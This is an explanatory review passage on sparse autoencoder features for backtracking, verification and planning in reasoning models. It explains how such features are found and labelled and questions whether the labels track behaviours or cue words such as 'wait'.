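# Sparse autoencoder features for backtracking, verification and planning in reasoning models, and how far their labels can be trusted

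## Reasoning models, sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal state into many components, which researchers call features. Since 2025, several groups have trained SAEs on reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and have reported features for backtracking, verification, uncertainty and planning. If those reports are right, people could tell from a model's internal state when it is checking its work, and could make it check more or less. But the features come without labels, and a wrong label added afterwards can look convincing for a long time.

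### What a reasoning model does

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further to get a reasoning model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a widely studied reasoning model. The company started with its base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A fixed rule scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working appeared between two set markers, but the working itself was not scored. Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and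 the answers grew much longer. At one point, the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly in passages where it reconsidered a step.

That experimental model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The released DeepSeek-R1 also learned from thousands of examples that reason in a conversational, human-like way, so its style of thinking aloud comes partly from those examples. DeepSeek-AI then trained several smaller models on the large one's output. SAE research usually uses these distilled models, largely because they take less compute to study. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a distilled model with 7 billion parameters because it reasons well and is small enough to analyze.

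A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which a distilled model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The model first plans to count the hexadecimal digits and multiply by four, which gives 20. It then expresses doubt about the result and changes its approach with a sentence that begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value". It converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and finds that this needs only 19 binary digits. Because the two answers conflict, it writes "Wait, let me check my calculations again", repeats the arithmetic and gets the same result. Finally, it identifies the error in the first method, which counted the leading zero in 0110, the binary form of the first 6, so the correct answer is 19.

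The trace contains the three behaviours that matter most here.

- Planning means setting out steps or sub-goals before carrying them out, as when the model proposes to count digits and multiply.
- Verification means checking a step or result already reached, as when it repeats the arithmetic.
- Backtracking means giving up a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point or trying another way, as when it drops the digit count for the decimal conversion.

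Verification and backtracking often occur together and are easily confused. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, gives instructions for sorting reasoning steps that classify the check as verification and only the turn to an alternative after a failed check as backtracking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) likewise ties backtracking to an explicit change of approach once the model detects an error. Not every study makes this distinction, and some group both behaviours under "reflection".

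Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue its trace 100 times from each sentence, and compared the final answers with those it reached when a sentence with a different meaning replaced the original. Sentences that plan, or express doubt and reconsider, affected the final answer more than sentences that calculate. In the trace above, the sentence that switches to decimal conversion had the largest effect. The experiment covered only 20 traces on ten mathematics problems, but it suggests that a feature that actually controlled such shifts would be worth finding.

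### Activations and directions

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model often used in this research, the list has 4,096 numbers.

Reading the numbers in an activation one at a time reveals little. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by spreading each concept over many of them. A concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers. The more of that pattern an activation contains, the more strongly the concept is present.

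Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, cite a growing body of work in support of the view that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This is still an assumption, and SAEs are built on it. It seems natural enough for a concept such as "Korean text", but it is much less obvious that a behaviour that unfolds over several sentences also has its own direction.

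### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates an activation x in three steps, using a few directions from a large dictionary.

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score. It multiplies x by a matrix E and adds an offset b, which works as an adjustable threshold for each entry.
2. An activation function σ (no relation to the activation x, despite the name) sets most of the scores to zero. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. The surviving scores are the feature strengths, f.
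3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant c. The directions are the columns of a matrix D.

In symbols:

f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, b, D and c over a very large number of activations so as to make the following quantity, the loss, small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of all m features and is weighted by λ. Because the dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers, an SAE without the penalty could copy its input without separating anything. The penalty makes the SAE represent each activation with few features.

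A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (3, 0.2, 2), and a dictionary of five directions. To keep things simple, let the encoder score each entry by how well its direction matches x, and let c be zero. (A real SAE learns its encoder separately.)

| Feature | Direction | Match with x | Offset | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 | 3 |
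| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.64 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.72 | 0 | 0 |

Two features are active, so the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). Feature 4 gets a fairly high match only because its direction overlaps with feature 1's. Some overlap is unavoidable because five directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions. The offset is meant to keep such false matches from activating features.

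The rebuilt activation misses x by 0.2 in one place, a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the loss is 2.54. If feature 2 had also fired, at 0.2, the copy would have been perfect, but the loss would have been 2.60. The SAE therefore has a lower loss when it leaves out the small remainder.

The penalty also causes training to push all strengths below their true values. If the SAE produced strengths of 2.75 and 1.75 in place of 3 and 2, the copy would be worse but the loss would fall to about 2.42. Cheng and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a Top-K rule, which keeps the K largest scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. With K = 2, the toy SAE keeps features 1 and 3 at full strength. Shu and colleagues note that this rule gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how many are needed.

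Galichin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 19th layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a billion tokens, half from general conversation and half from reasoning data. The SAE has 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions, and about 86 features fire on an average token. Its reconstructions explain 68.5% of the variance in the original activations. The features therefore miss nearly a third of the variance, and if part of the mechanism for backtracking lies there, searching the features won't find it.

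### Numbers first, names later

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of numbered directions and a rule for computing their strengths. The directions have no names, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. *Position* (2025), which argues for SAEs as tools of discovery, distinguishes a feature, which is a number that represents the input, from a concept, which is a quality the input may or may not have. Labeling a feature means claiming, in a short description, that it tracks a particular concept.

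Feature 4416 in Cheng and colleagues' SAE shows how such a claim comes about. The researchers labeled it "Reasoning Monitor" after looking at the passages where it fired most strongly. Some of those passages fit the label, such as one where the model says that its approach may not be working, but another is a running calculation of 8.97 squared. Someone else reading the same passages might have called the feature "trial-and-error arithmetic", and nothing in the SAE determines which label is right.

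*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If a model nearly always writes "wait" when it changes course, the word and the change of course would reach the SAE as a single pattern, and the labeller would have to choose which to name.

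### Two sides of a feature

Labellers can use evidence from a feature's input side, which is the text on which it fires, and from its output side, which is its effect on the words the model writes next.

A labeller can estimate a feature's effect on the output by running the feature's direction through the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest scores. A more direct method is to intervene on the model while it runs.

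Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Galichin and colleagues add the direction multiplied by γ times the highest strength recorded for the feature, with γ = 2 in their main experiments. If feature 3 of the toy SAE had never gone above 4, steering would add 8 to the last number of the activation, turning (3, 0.2, 2) into (3, 0.2, 10). That is far stronger than anything the model produced unaided, which matters when interpreting a dramatic steering effect.

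Ablation instead sets a feature's strength to zero, or reduces it, to see what the model loses. Removing feature 3 in the toy case gives (3, 0, 0), which differs from the original activation in two places. One difference comes from removing the feature and the other from the SAE's own copying error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the ablated activation with the rebuilt one, (3, 0, 2), rather than the original.

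The text that activates a feature can differ in meaning from the output the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the idea of war. Neither description is a good label alone, but together they explain the feature, which serves phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

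Other features respond to the input but have hardly any effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined a feature that fires reliably on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little changed almost nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature for "hair" did not fire on the word, but moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

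Arad and colleagues scored a random sample of features from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models on how well they detect input and how well they drive output. Features rarely scored high on both. Early layers mostly hold features that detect input, and late layers mostly hold features that drive output. From roughly half to two thirds of the way through the model, both scores are low. Galichin and colleagues chose a layer about 60% of the way through a different model. The pattern may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason not to assume that a reasoning feature from such a layer will have the effect suggested by the text where it activates.

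### Three questions for a "backtracking feature"

Suppose a researcher reports a backtracking feature. Three questions decide how much the label is worth.

To test whether a feature fires where the model backtracks, someone must first mark those places by hand, with a list of keywords or with another language model, and the result depends on the method. In the hexadecimal trace, GPT-4o, which Bogdan and colleagues used to classify the sentences, labelled the switch to decimal conversion as planning, though the reasoning model also abandons its first method there. That sentence does not contain the word "wait". Two others begin with "Wait", but in one the model checks whether its rule always holds and concludes that it does, and in the other it rechecks its arithmetic. A true backtracking feature should fire on the switch and not on the other two sentences. A feature that only detects "wait"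 would get all three wrong, yet it could still seem to detect backtracking over thousands of traces, because the word and the behaviour often occur together.

If a feature controls backtracking, amplifying it should produce more real changes of course, and ablating it should produce fewer. Counting the word "wait" is not enough to test this, because a feature can promote the word without changing the reasoning that follows. One should also not expect the effect to look the same in every context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many different contexts in a small Gemma 2 model, and found that the resulting changes in the logits seldom pointed in one consistent direction. The changes were most scattered for features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, rather than a fact. Backtracking looks more like an operation, since what the model should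 write next depends on what it has just given up.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it must not fire on ordinary text that borrows the phrases of reasoning, and it must keep firing when the reasoning is reworded. Ma and colleagues stress that a feature that only detects the word "wait" can pass the usual tests, because it fires far more on reasoning traces than on other text and steering it can make the model write the word more often. Exposing such a feature requires examples that separate the word from the behaviour. A true backtracking feature, for instance, should not fire on "wait for me at the station" but should fire on "on reflection, the first method cannot work".

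## Features found by the words they fire on

The easiest evidence to collect about a feature is the text it fires on. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how strongly the feature fires on each token, and reads the passages where it fires most strongly. Many searches for reasoning features start this way because it requires no intervention on the model. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so the researcher also needs a way to choose which ones to examine.

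### SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the internals of AI models, trained SAEs on the original 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents them as the first public SAEs for a "true" reasoning model. "True" apparently excludes distilled models, because SAEs for those already existed. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* (2025), a page on a feature-browsing website, lists SAEs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in February 2025.

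Goodfire released two SAEs for layer 37 of the model. It trained one on its own collection of reasoning data, which it also published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. According to the configuration file in Goodfire's SAE repository, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE takes activations of 7,168 numbers, has four times as many features (28,672) and keeps the 128 strongest on each token.

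Few outside researchers can run a model this large, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can use them to compare a feature's label with those passages. The databases are less useful for finding what a backtracking feature misses, because its list leaves out passages where the model backtracks but the feature doesn't activate.

According to Goodfire, the SAEs learned many features for behaviours central to reasoning models, "such as backtracking". Its evidence is five features from the general reasoning SAE, picked because they looked good. They do not show how many such features exist or how often each one fires in the wrong place. The two steering examples in the post use features for division and for answering quickly, so the only evidence for the backtracking claim is the text the features fire on. Goodfire first uploaded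 an incorrect version of the reasoning SAE and replaced it on 17 April, so feature numbers noted from the first file may not match the published examples.

Goodfire now routinely collects activations from very large models, and its *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another large reasoning model. Reading features is still slow, and a person can get through a few hundred at most. Galichin and colleagues therefore built a score that ranks features before anyone reads them.

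### A vocabulary of ten words

Galichin and colleagues start from a hypothesis: certain words mark the moments at which a model reasons. To find those words, they took problems from OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of reasoning data, and compared formal reference solutions with the solutions DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same problems. They sorted words by how much more often DeepSeek-R1 used them, kept those at the top of the list, and removed words that are very common in Google's corpus of digitized books. From the remaining candidates they chose ten by hand:

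"alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but", "another".

The researchers made much of this choice by hand. They kept "but", which is too common to pass the filter, because earlier studies of human discussion and their own analysis linked it to turns in reasoning. They count "but" and "another" only when capitalized, on the grounds that the lower-case forms mostly appear in other contexts. They treat "let me" as one unit because the model nearly always writes the words together.

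The comparison also mixes reasoning with tone. A formal solution leaves out "hmm" whether or not its writer hesitated, and DeepSeek-R1 learned its conversational style partly from examples. The words also mark different behaviours. "Therefore" usually introduces a conclusion. In the hexadecimal trace, "alternatively" introduces the change of method and "wait" introduces the recheck, so the list covers backtracking and verification without separating them.

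To test whether the words matter, Galichin and colleagues stopped the model from writing them while it reasoned. As a control, they banned ten other words, randomly sampled by their frequency in reasoning traces, and averaged the results over ten samples. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

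| Banned words | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| The ten reasoning words | 20.0 | 86.6 | 41.9 |
| Ten random words | 48.6 | 89.4 | 48.5 |

Banning reasoning words clearly reduced accuracy more than banning random words, especially on the competition problems, and it shortened the traces. On MATH-500, however, the drop from banning random words was more than half as large. The experiment is good evidence that the model needs these words, or the steps they introduce, to solve hard problems, but it is not evidence about any feature, because a feature can fire on an important word without contributing to the step that follows.

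### ReasonScore

With the vocabulary fixed, Galichin and colleagues looked for features that are active around those words. They drew a window around each occurrence, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, because a feature involved in a shift of reasoning should also fire as the model approaches the shift and moves on from it. They then measured every feature on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts-114k, inside and outside the windows. The score for feature i is

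ReasonScoreᵢ = [μᵢ(in) / Σⱼ μⱼ(in)] · Hᵢ^α − μᵢ(out) / Σⱼ μⱼ(out)

Here μᵢ(in) is the average strength of feature i inside the windows. Dividing it by the sum over all features gives the feature's share of all the activity there. The part after the minus sign is the same share outside the windows, so a feature that is equally busy everywhere gains nothing. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature spreads over the vocabulary:

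Hᵢ = −(1 / log n) · Σᵣ pᵢ(r) · log pᵢ(r)

Here n is the number of words, and pᵢ(r) is the fraction of the feature's window activity that falls around word r. H is 1 if the feature responds equally around every word and 0 if it responds around only one. The exponent α, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls the strength of this entropy penalty.

A three-word example shows the effect. Features A and B each have 1.0% of the activity inside the windows and 0.2% outside, and differ only in how their activity is spread over the words.

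| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the three words | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 |
| H | 0.359 | 0.991 |
| H to the power 0.7 | 0.488 | 0.994 |
| Score | 0.010 × 0.488 − 0.002 ≈ 0.003 | 0.010 × 0.994 − 0.002 ≈ 0.008 |

Feature A loses about half of its credit because it responds almost entirely to one word. (Both shares are larger than is realistic. The highest score in the actual SAE is about 0.005.)

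The penalty lowers the rank of features that only detect "wait", but it also penalises true backtracking features. These should also fire unevenly across the ten words, because a model that gives up a method is likely to write "alternatively" or "wait" and unlikely to write "therefore". If such a feature split its activity equally between two of the words, H would be 0.30 and the feature would keep only 43% of its share inside the windows. A feature for hesitant language in general would keep nearly all of its share. The ranking therefore favours broad features over ones that track a specific behaviour.

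The windows cause two further problems. First, they can overlap. In "Wait, let me check my calculations again", "Wait" comes two tokens before "let", so it falls inside the window for "let me" as well as its own. A feature that fires only on "Wait" is therefore counted as active around both, which raises its entropy. Second, a window covers only about six tokens. If a feature stayed active through the whole decimal conversion in the hexadecimal trace, most of its activity would fall outside the window and lower its score.

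### From 65,536 features to 46

Galichin and colleagues kept the features that scored above the 0.997 quantile, about 200 of 65,536. The scores have no natural break at that cutoff, which the researchers chose partly because 200 features are few enough to read by hand.

For each of the 200 they looked at the passages that activated the feature and at its effect on the logits. They kept a feature if it met three criteria:

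1. When the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the context.
2. The feature fires in varied examples of reasoning tasks.
3. Its activation affects logits that a person can interpret and that correspond to reasoning.

The first criterion requires the concept to be present when the feature fires, but doesn't require the feature to fire whenever the concept is present. A feature that fires on only one backtrack in fifty could meet it. The third criterion covers the feature's effect on the output, but a feature that raises the logits of "wait" and "maybe", the words the search began with, would probably count as corresponding to reasoning.

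Galichin and colleagues sorted the 46 features that passed into uncertainty (hesitation and doubt), exploration (considering several possibilities) and reflection (revisiting and reevaluating earlier steps). Backtracking has no category of its own. Dropping one method and trying another would fall under exploration or reflection, depending on which part of the switch the reader noticed, and a plain recheck would also be reflection. The researchers could not confidently classify the other candidates because their firing patterns were ambiguous, and they acknowledge that some of those may also contribute to reasoning. It is slightly unclear which features are in the final set, because an appendix table that groups the verified features contains 51 distinct feature numbers, not 46.

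The published passages are only about ten tokens long, and some support their labels better than others. One uncertainty feature fires on "a bit of a dilemma", "This is a bit ambiguous" and "So there's a conflict", which share a meaning but little wording, as one would expect if the feature tracks doubt. Another fires on "But this is unclear", "But this is speculative" and "But this is just a guess". These all express doubt, but they also all begin with "But this is", so we can't tell whether the feature responds to the doubt or the wording. Hardly any passage is long enough to show what the model did next, so readers usually cannot check whether it changed course.

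Galichin and colleagues repeated the search on a different reasoning model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B-v1, and again found features that they labelled as uncertainty, exploration and reflection. But their examples give reason to doubt these labels. For one of the four features they show, all four passages contain "perhaps". For another, all four contain "But", followed by "how to" in three of them and "what if" in the fourth.

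They also trained SAEs on five other layers of the distilled model and looked for features with similar firing patterns. At layer 15, 39.5% of the reasoning features had a close match, against 24.0% of randomly chosen features. At layer 23, the figures were 60.5% and 31.0%. The 200 candidates are therefore not just a product of one layer. But the comparison uses only where features fire, so a feature that only detects the word "perhaps" would match just as well if it existed in several layers.

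The two versions of Galichin and colleagues' paper give different figures for the variance the SAE explains. The 68.5% comes from the extended version. The conference version, published in March 2026, gives 84.2% for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of training data and almost the same number of active features. The 46 features and the steps used to find them are the same in both versions.

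### Comparing reasoning text with other text

ReasonScore compares parts of reasoning traces with each other. Contrastive selection, the other common method, compares reasoning text with another kind of text and picks the features that fire much more on the reasoning. It doesn't need a list of words. Ma and colleagues use it to find candidate features for their tests.

They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, cut to 64 tokens each. For every feature they recorded the highest strength it reached in each text. They then computed Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

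d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

The denominator s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the strengths vary within the groups. If a feature averages 3.0 on reasoning text and 1.5 on other text, and s is 2, then d is 0.75. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues ranked all features by d and kept the top 100. Two other measures, how well a feature sorts texts into the two groups and how often it fires in each, gave similar results.

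In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, the top 100 features had an average d of 0.675 with mathematical reasoning traces and 0.781 with general ones. These effects are moderate: if activation strengths followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.675 would mean that a feature fires more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random other text about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 instruction-following models, which are not reasoning models in the sense used here, gave higher averages, up to 1.043. The SAEs differ in size and training data, so the averages can't be used to rank the models. But a model without reasoning training can still show a large contrast simply because its input looks like reasoning.

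Ma and colleagues list several studies that use some form of contrast, by Venhoff and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. They group Galichin and colleagues with these because ReasonScore also rests on differences in activation. Ma and colleagues chose Cohen's d as their measure, though the earlier studies did not necessarily use it. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extract features from ordinary step-by-step answers, which they divide into a verbal process and a symbolic one. They then steer with the features, mainly on mathematics problems, and list this narrow focus as a limitation.

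Any contrast is weakened by the fact that its two groups of text differ in more than one way. A mathematical reasoning trace differs from a web page in subject, notation and first-person tone, and a feature that tracks any of these gets a high d. One remedy is to compare reasoning with reasoning, as *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) does with 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring attempts from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used. Both groups contain reasoning in the same format, which removes much of the difference in style. But, as the title indicates, the groups can still differ in how complete the solutions are, and a feature that only detects a finished solution would separate them.

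### Word or behaviour

Correlation with text shows where a feature fires, but not whether it tracks the behaviour or the word that usually comes with it. Knowing where it fires is enough to reject some labels, for instance if a supposed backtracking feature fires mostly on routine arithmetic. It may also be enough for monitoring, because a feature that reliably fires when a model checks its work is a usable signal whatever the reason for the match.

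Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour the word. They model an activation on reasoning text as a·v₁ + b·g. The direction v₁ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, scattered at random over k − 1 further directions, and b sets its overall size. In this idealized setting an SAE with sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from every strength and sets whatever is smaller than that to zero. The cue survives because all of its strength lies along one direction. The varying part consists of many small pieces, and most of them fall below the cut. The SAE recovers at most this fraction of the varying part, measured by squared size:

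√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If the varying part occupies 16 directions, u is 1 and the SAE recovers at most 48% of that part. With 64 directions the limit is about 5%, and with 256 it is below 0.01%.

The model simplifies real SAEs by giving the SAE one dictionary entry per direction. A trained SAE has a much larger dictionary and could learn a separate entry for a combination of directions that occurs often. Ma and colleagues use the result to motivate their experiments, which include inserting the words into ordinary text. They don't present it as proof that any given feature is a word detector.

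Suppose, as an invented example, that a model changes course 100 times in a set of traces and writes "wait" on 90 of those occasions. It also writes "wait" 30 times when it only rechecks a step. A feature that detects the word would fire 120 times, catch 90% of the changes of course and be right 75% of the time, which would look respectable for a backtracking feature. Only the 10 changes of course without "wait" and the 30 rechecks with it could show that the feature detects the word rather than backtracking.

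## Behaviours found by grouping whole sentences

Rechecking a step or giving up a method usually takes a model at least a sentence, but the SAEs described so far work on one token at a time. Some researchers therefore train SAEs on one activation per sentence, hoping the training will produce features for whole behaviours so that they don't have to search for them from a list of words such as "wait".

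### Why sentences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* that single tokens cannot explain a reasoning behaviour, because the same token plays different roles in different contexts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* that a token-level SAE has to encode everything in an activation, so its features mix new information from the current step with information already in the text.

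Yang and colleagues' remedy is an SAE whose encoder and decoder both have access to the earlier steps. The encoder compresses each new step into a sparse vector, and the decoder reconstructs the step from that vector and the earlier steps, so the vector need not store a number copied from the previous step. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors predicted the first token of a step in grade-school problems with a perplexity of about 4, against 61 for a statistical baseline and 104 for a token-level SAE read at the step's last token. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options.) Much of that advantage is built in, since the decoder needs to know how a step starts to reconstruct it. Predicting whether a step is correct is a fairer test. On that test, the step-level vectors beat the best token-level result on grade-school problems (79% and 81% against 74%) but fell slightly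 short on harder ones (83% and 86% against 87%). The encoder starts from a small Qwen or Llama model and changes during training, so its features do not describe the internal state of a fixed reasoning model.

The two studies most relevant to backtracking use an ordinary SAE and change only its input. Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the line break between steps. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, average the activations of all tokens in a sentence.

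Averaging weakens the influence of a single word, so in a sentence of nine tokens the activation on "Wait" gets one ninth of the weight. But the activations on later tokens also carry information about earlier ones, and in a three-word sentence a cue word still has a lot of weight. The activation at the line break has a different weakness, because it helps the model choose the first word of the next step, which is often "Wait" or "Alternatively".

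### Steps read at the line break

Zhang and colleagues call their method RISE. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model, answer 500 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and split its answers into steps at the line breaks. They then ran each question and answer back through the model and recorded the activation on every line break. The SAE they trained on these activations has 2,048 features, which is few for activations of 1,536 numbers. They chose so few because they expect reasoning behaviours to be much simpler than language as a whole.

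Training used no labels. Afterwards, GPT-5 sorted every step into one of three classes: reflection (checking earlier reasoning and expressing uncertainty), backtracking (explicitly dropping the current strategy for another) and others. The instructions give GPT-5 each step without the ones before it. This makes backtracking harder to identify, because a step that begins "Alternatively" may abandon a method or confirm a result that the model keeps. A keyword list gave the same label as GPT-5 on more than 85% of steps, so GPT-5's labels do little to separate the behaviours from the words that usually accompany them.

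Zhang and colleagues picked out the features that responded most strongly to each class and examined where their directions lie. On a two-dimensional map of the final layer's dictionary, the features for reflection and for backtracking form fairly tight clusters, while those for other steps are scattered. They measured the clustering with silhouette scores. A point at an average distance a from its own group and b from the nearest other group scores (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With b = 5, the score is 0.6 when a = 2 and 0.2 when a = 4.

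Reflection and backtracking separated clearly from other steps but only modestly from each other. The separation was generally stronger in later layers. Zhang and colleagues normalized the scores across layers, so their curves show which layers have the greatest separation, but not how large it is.

The overlap may only reflect how often the two behaviours occur together, or the features may track a hesitant tone that both kinds of step share. Either way, RISE did not produce a single, separate feature for each behaviour. Before steering, Zhang and colleagues discarded features that responded strongly to several behaviours and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single vector.

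### What the recovery theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the dictionary. Their theorem starts from the assumption that each activation is a weighted sum of a few behaviour directions from a fixed list, plus a little noise. It concludes that, with unlimited data, any solution at which training can settle contains those directions, up to their order and scale. Besides an SAE that uses ReLU, it requires the following:

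- The directions must not overlap much. The cosine similarity between any two (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) stays below a limit μ.
- Few behaviours may be active at once. The number k has to be small compared with 1/μ.
- Every active behaviour must have at least a minimum strength α.

Suppose three behaviours are active, each with strength 1, no two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1 in magnitude, and the noise is at most 0.1. Matching the activation against an active behaviour's direction gives at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Matching it against an inactive behaviour's direction gives at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore identifies the active behaviours correctly.

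The proof assumes that every active behaviour has strength exactly α when it bounds the interference between them, but the theorem only requires a strength of at least α. If two of the three active behaviours had strength 4, the match for the weakest one could fall to 0.1 and the match for an absent behaviour could rise to 1.0, so no threshold could separate active behaviours from absent ones.

The true directions are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions about overlap and sparsity on the SAE's own dictionary. This is weak support, because they trained the SAE to use few features, and it would do so even if the model's activations had a different structure. Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not show whether the recovered directions correspond to behaviours, topics or styles of wording.

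### Five to fifty groups

Venhoff and colleagues shrank the dictionary much further. They studied nine reasoning models: four distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained only with reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B, trained on example reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. They took the sentences from the models' answers to 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, including law and medicine. For each model they trained Top-K SAEs at six layers, with between 5 and 50 features, and let at most three features fire on a sentence.

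With so few features, the SAE effectively sorts sentences into groups. OpenAI's o4-mini model named each group from the 100 sentences that activated its feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group. It wrote a title and a description of what belongs in the group and what does not. o4-mini was told that the sentences share a role in the reasoning and asked to identify "the precise cognitive function" they serve, so a group whose sentences shared only a topic or wording would probably still be named for a function.

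Venhoff and colleagues scored each set of groups in three ways, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

- Consistency: the judge reads a group's title and description and decides which sentences in a mixed sample belong to it. The score is F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the group's sentences and includes few others.
- Completeness: the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its assigned group.
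- Independence: the judge rates from 0 to 10 how similar two groups are. The score is the share of pairs rated below 5. In a set of 15 groups there are 105 pairs, so if 9 of them are too similar the score is 96/105, or 0.91.

The completeness score measures how well sentences fit the groups they are in, so its name is misleading. A rare behaviour could be placed in a broad group and hardly affect the average. All three scores also depend on how one language model interprets titles that another language model wrote.

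The average of the three scores rises with the number of groups, but flattens at an "elbow" between 10 and 20. Venhoff and colleagues take this to mean that about 10 to 20 groups represent the reasoning well. They selected 5 to 15 groups for each model, because some elbows came earlier. They rescaled the scores so that each model's worst configuration gets 0 and its best gets 1, so a rise in the raw score from 0.70 to 0.74 would look as steep as one from 0.20 to 0.90.

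The table lists the full set for the distilled model that Zhang and colleagues also studied, with 15 groups from layer 4 of 28.

| Group | Sentence with the strongest activation |
|---|---|
| Problem Restatement | The model sets out a question about a woman with diabetes |
| Summarizing Problem Details | A patient's age and symptoms |
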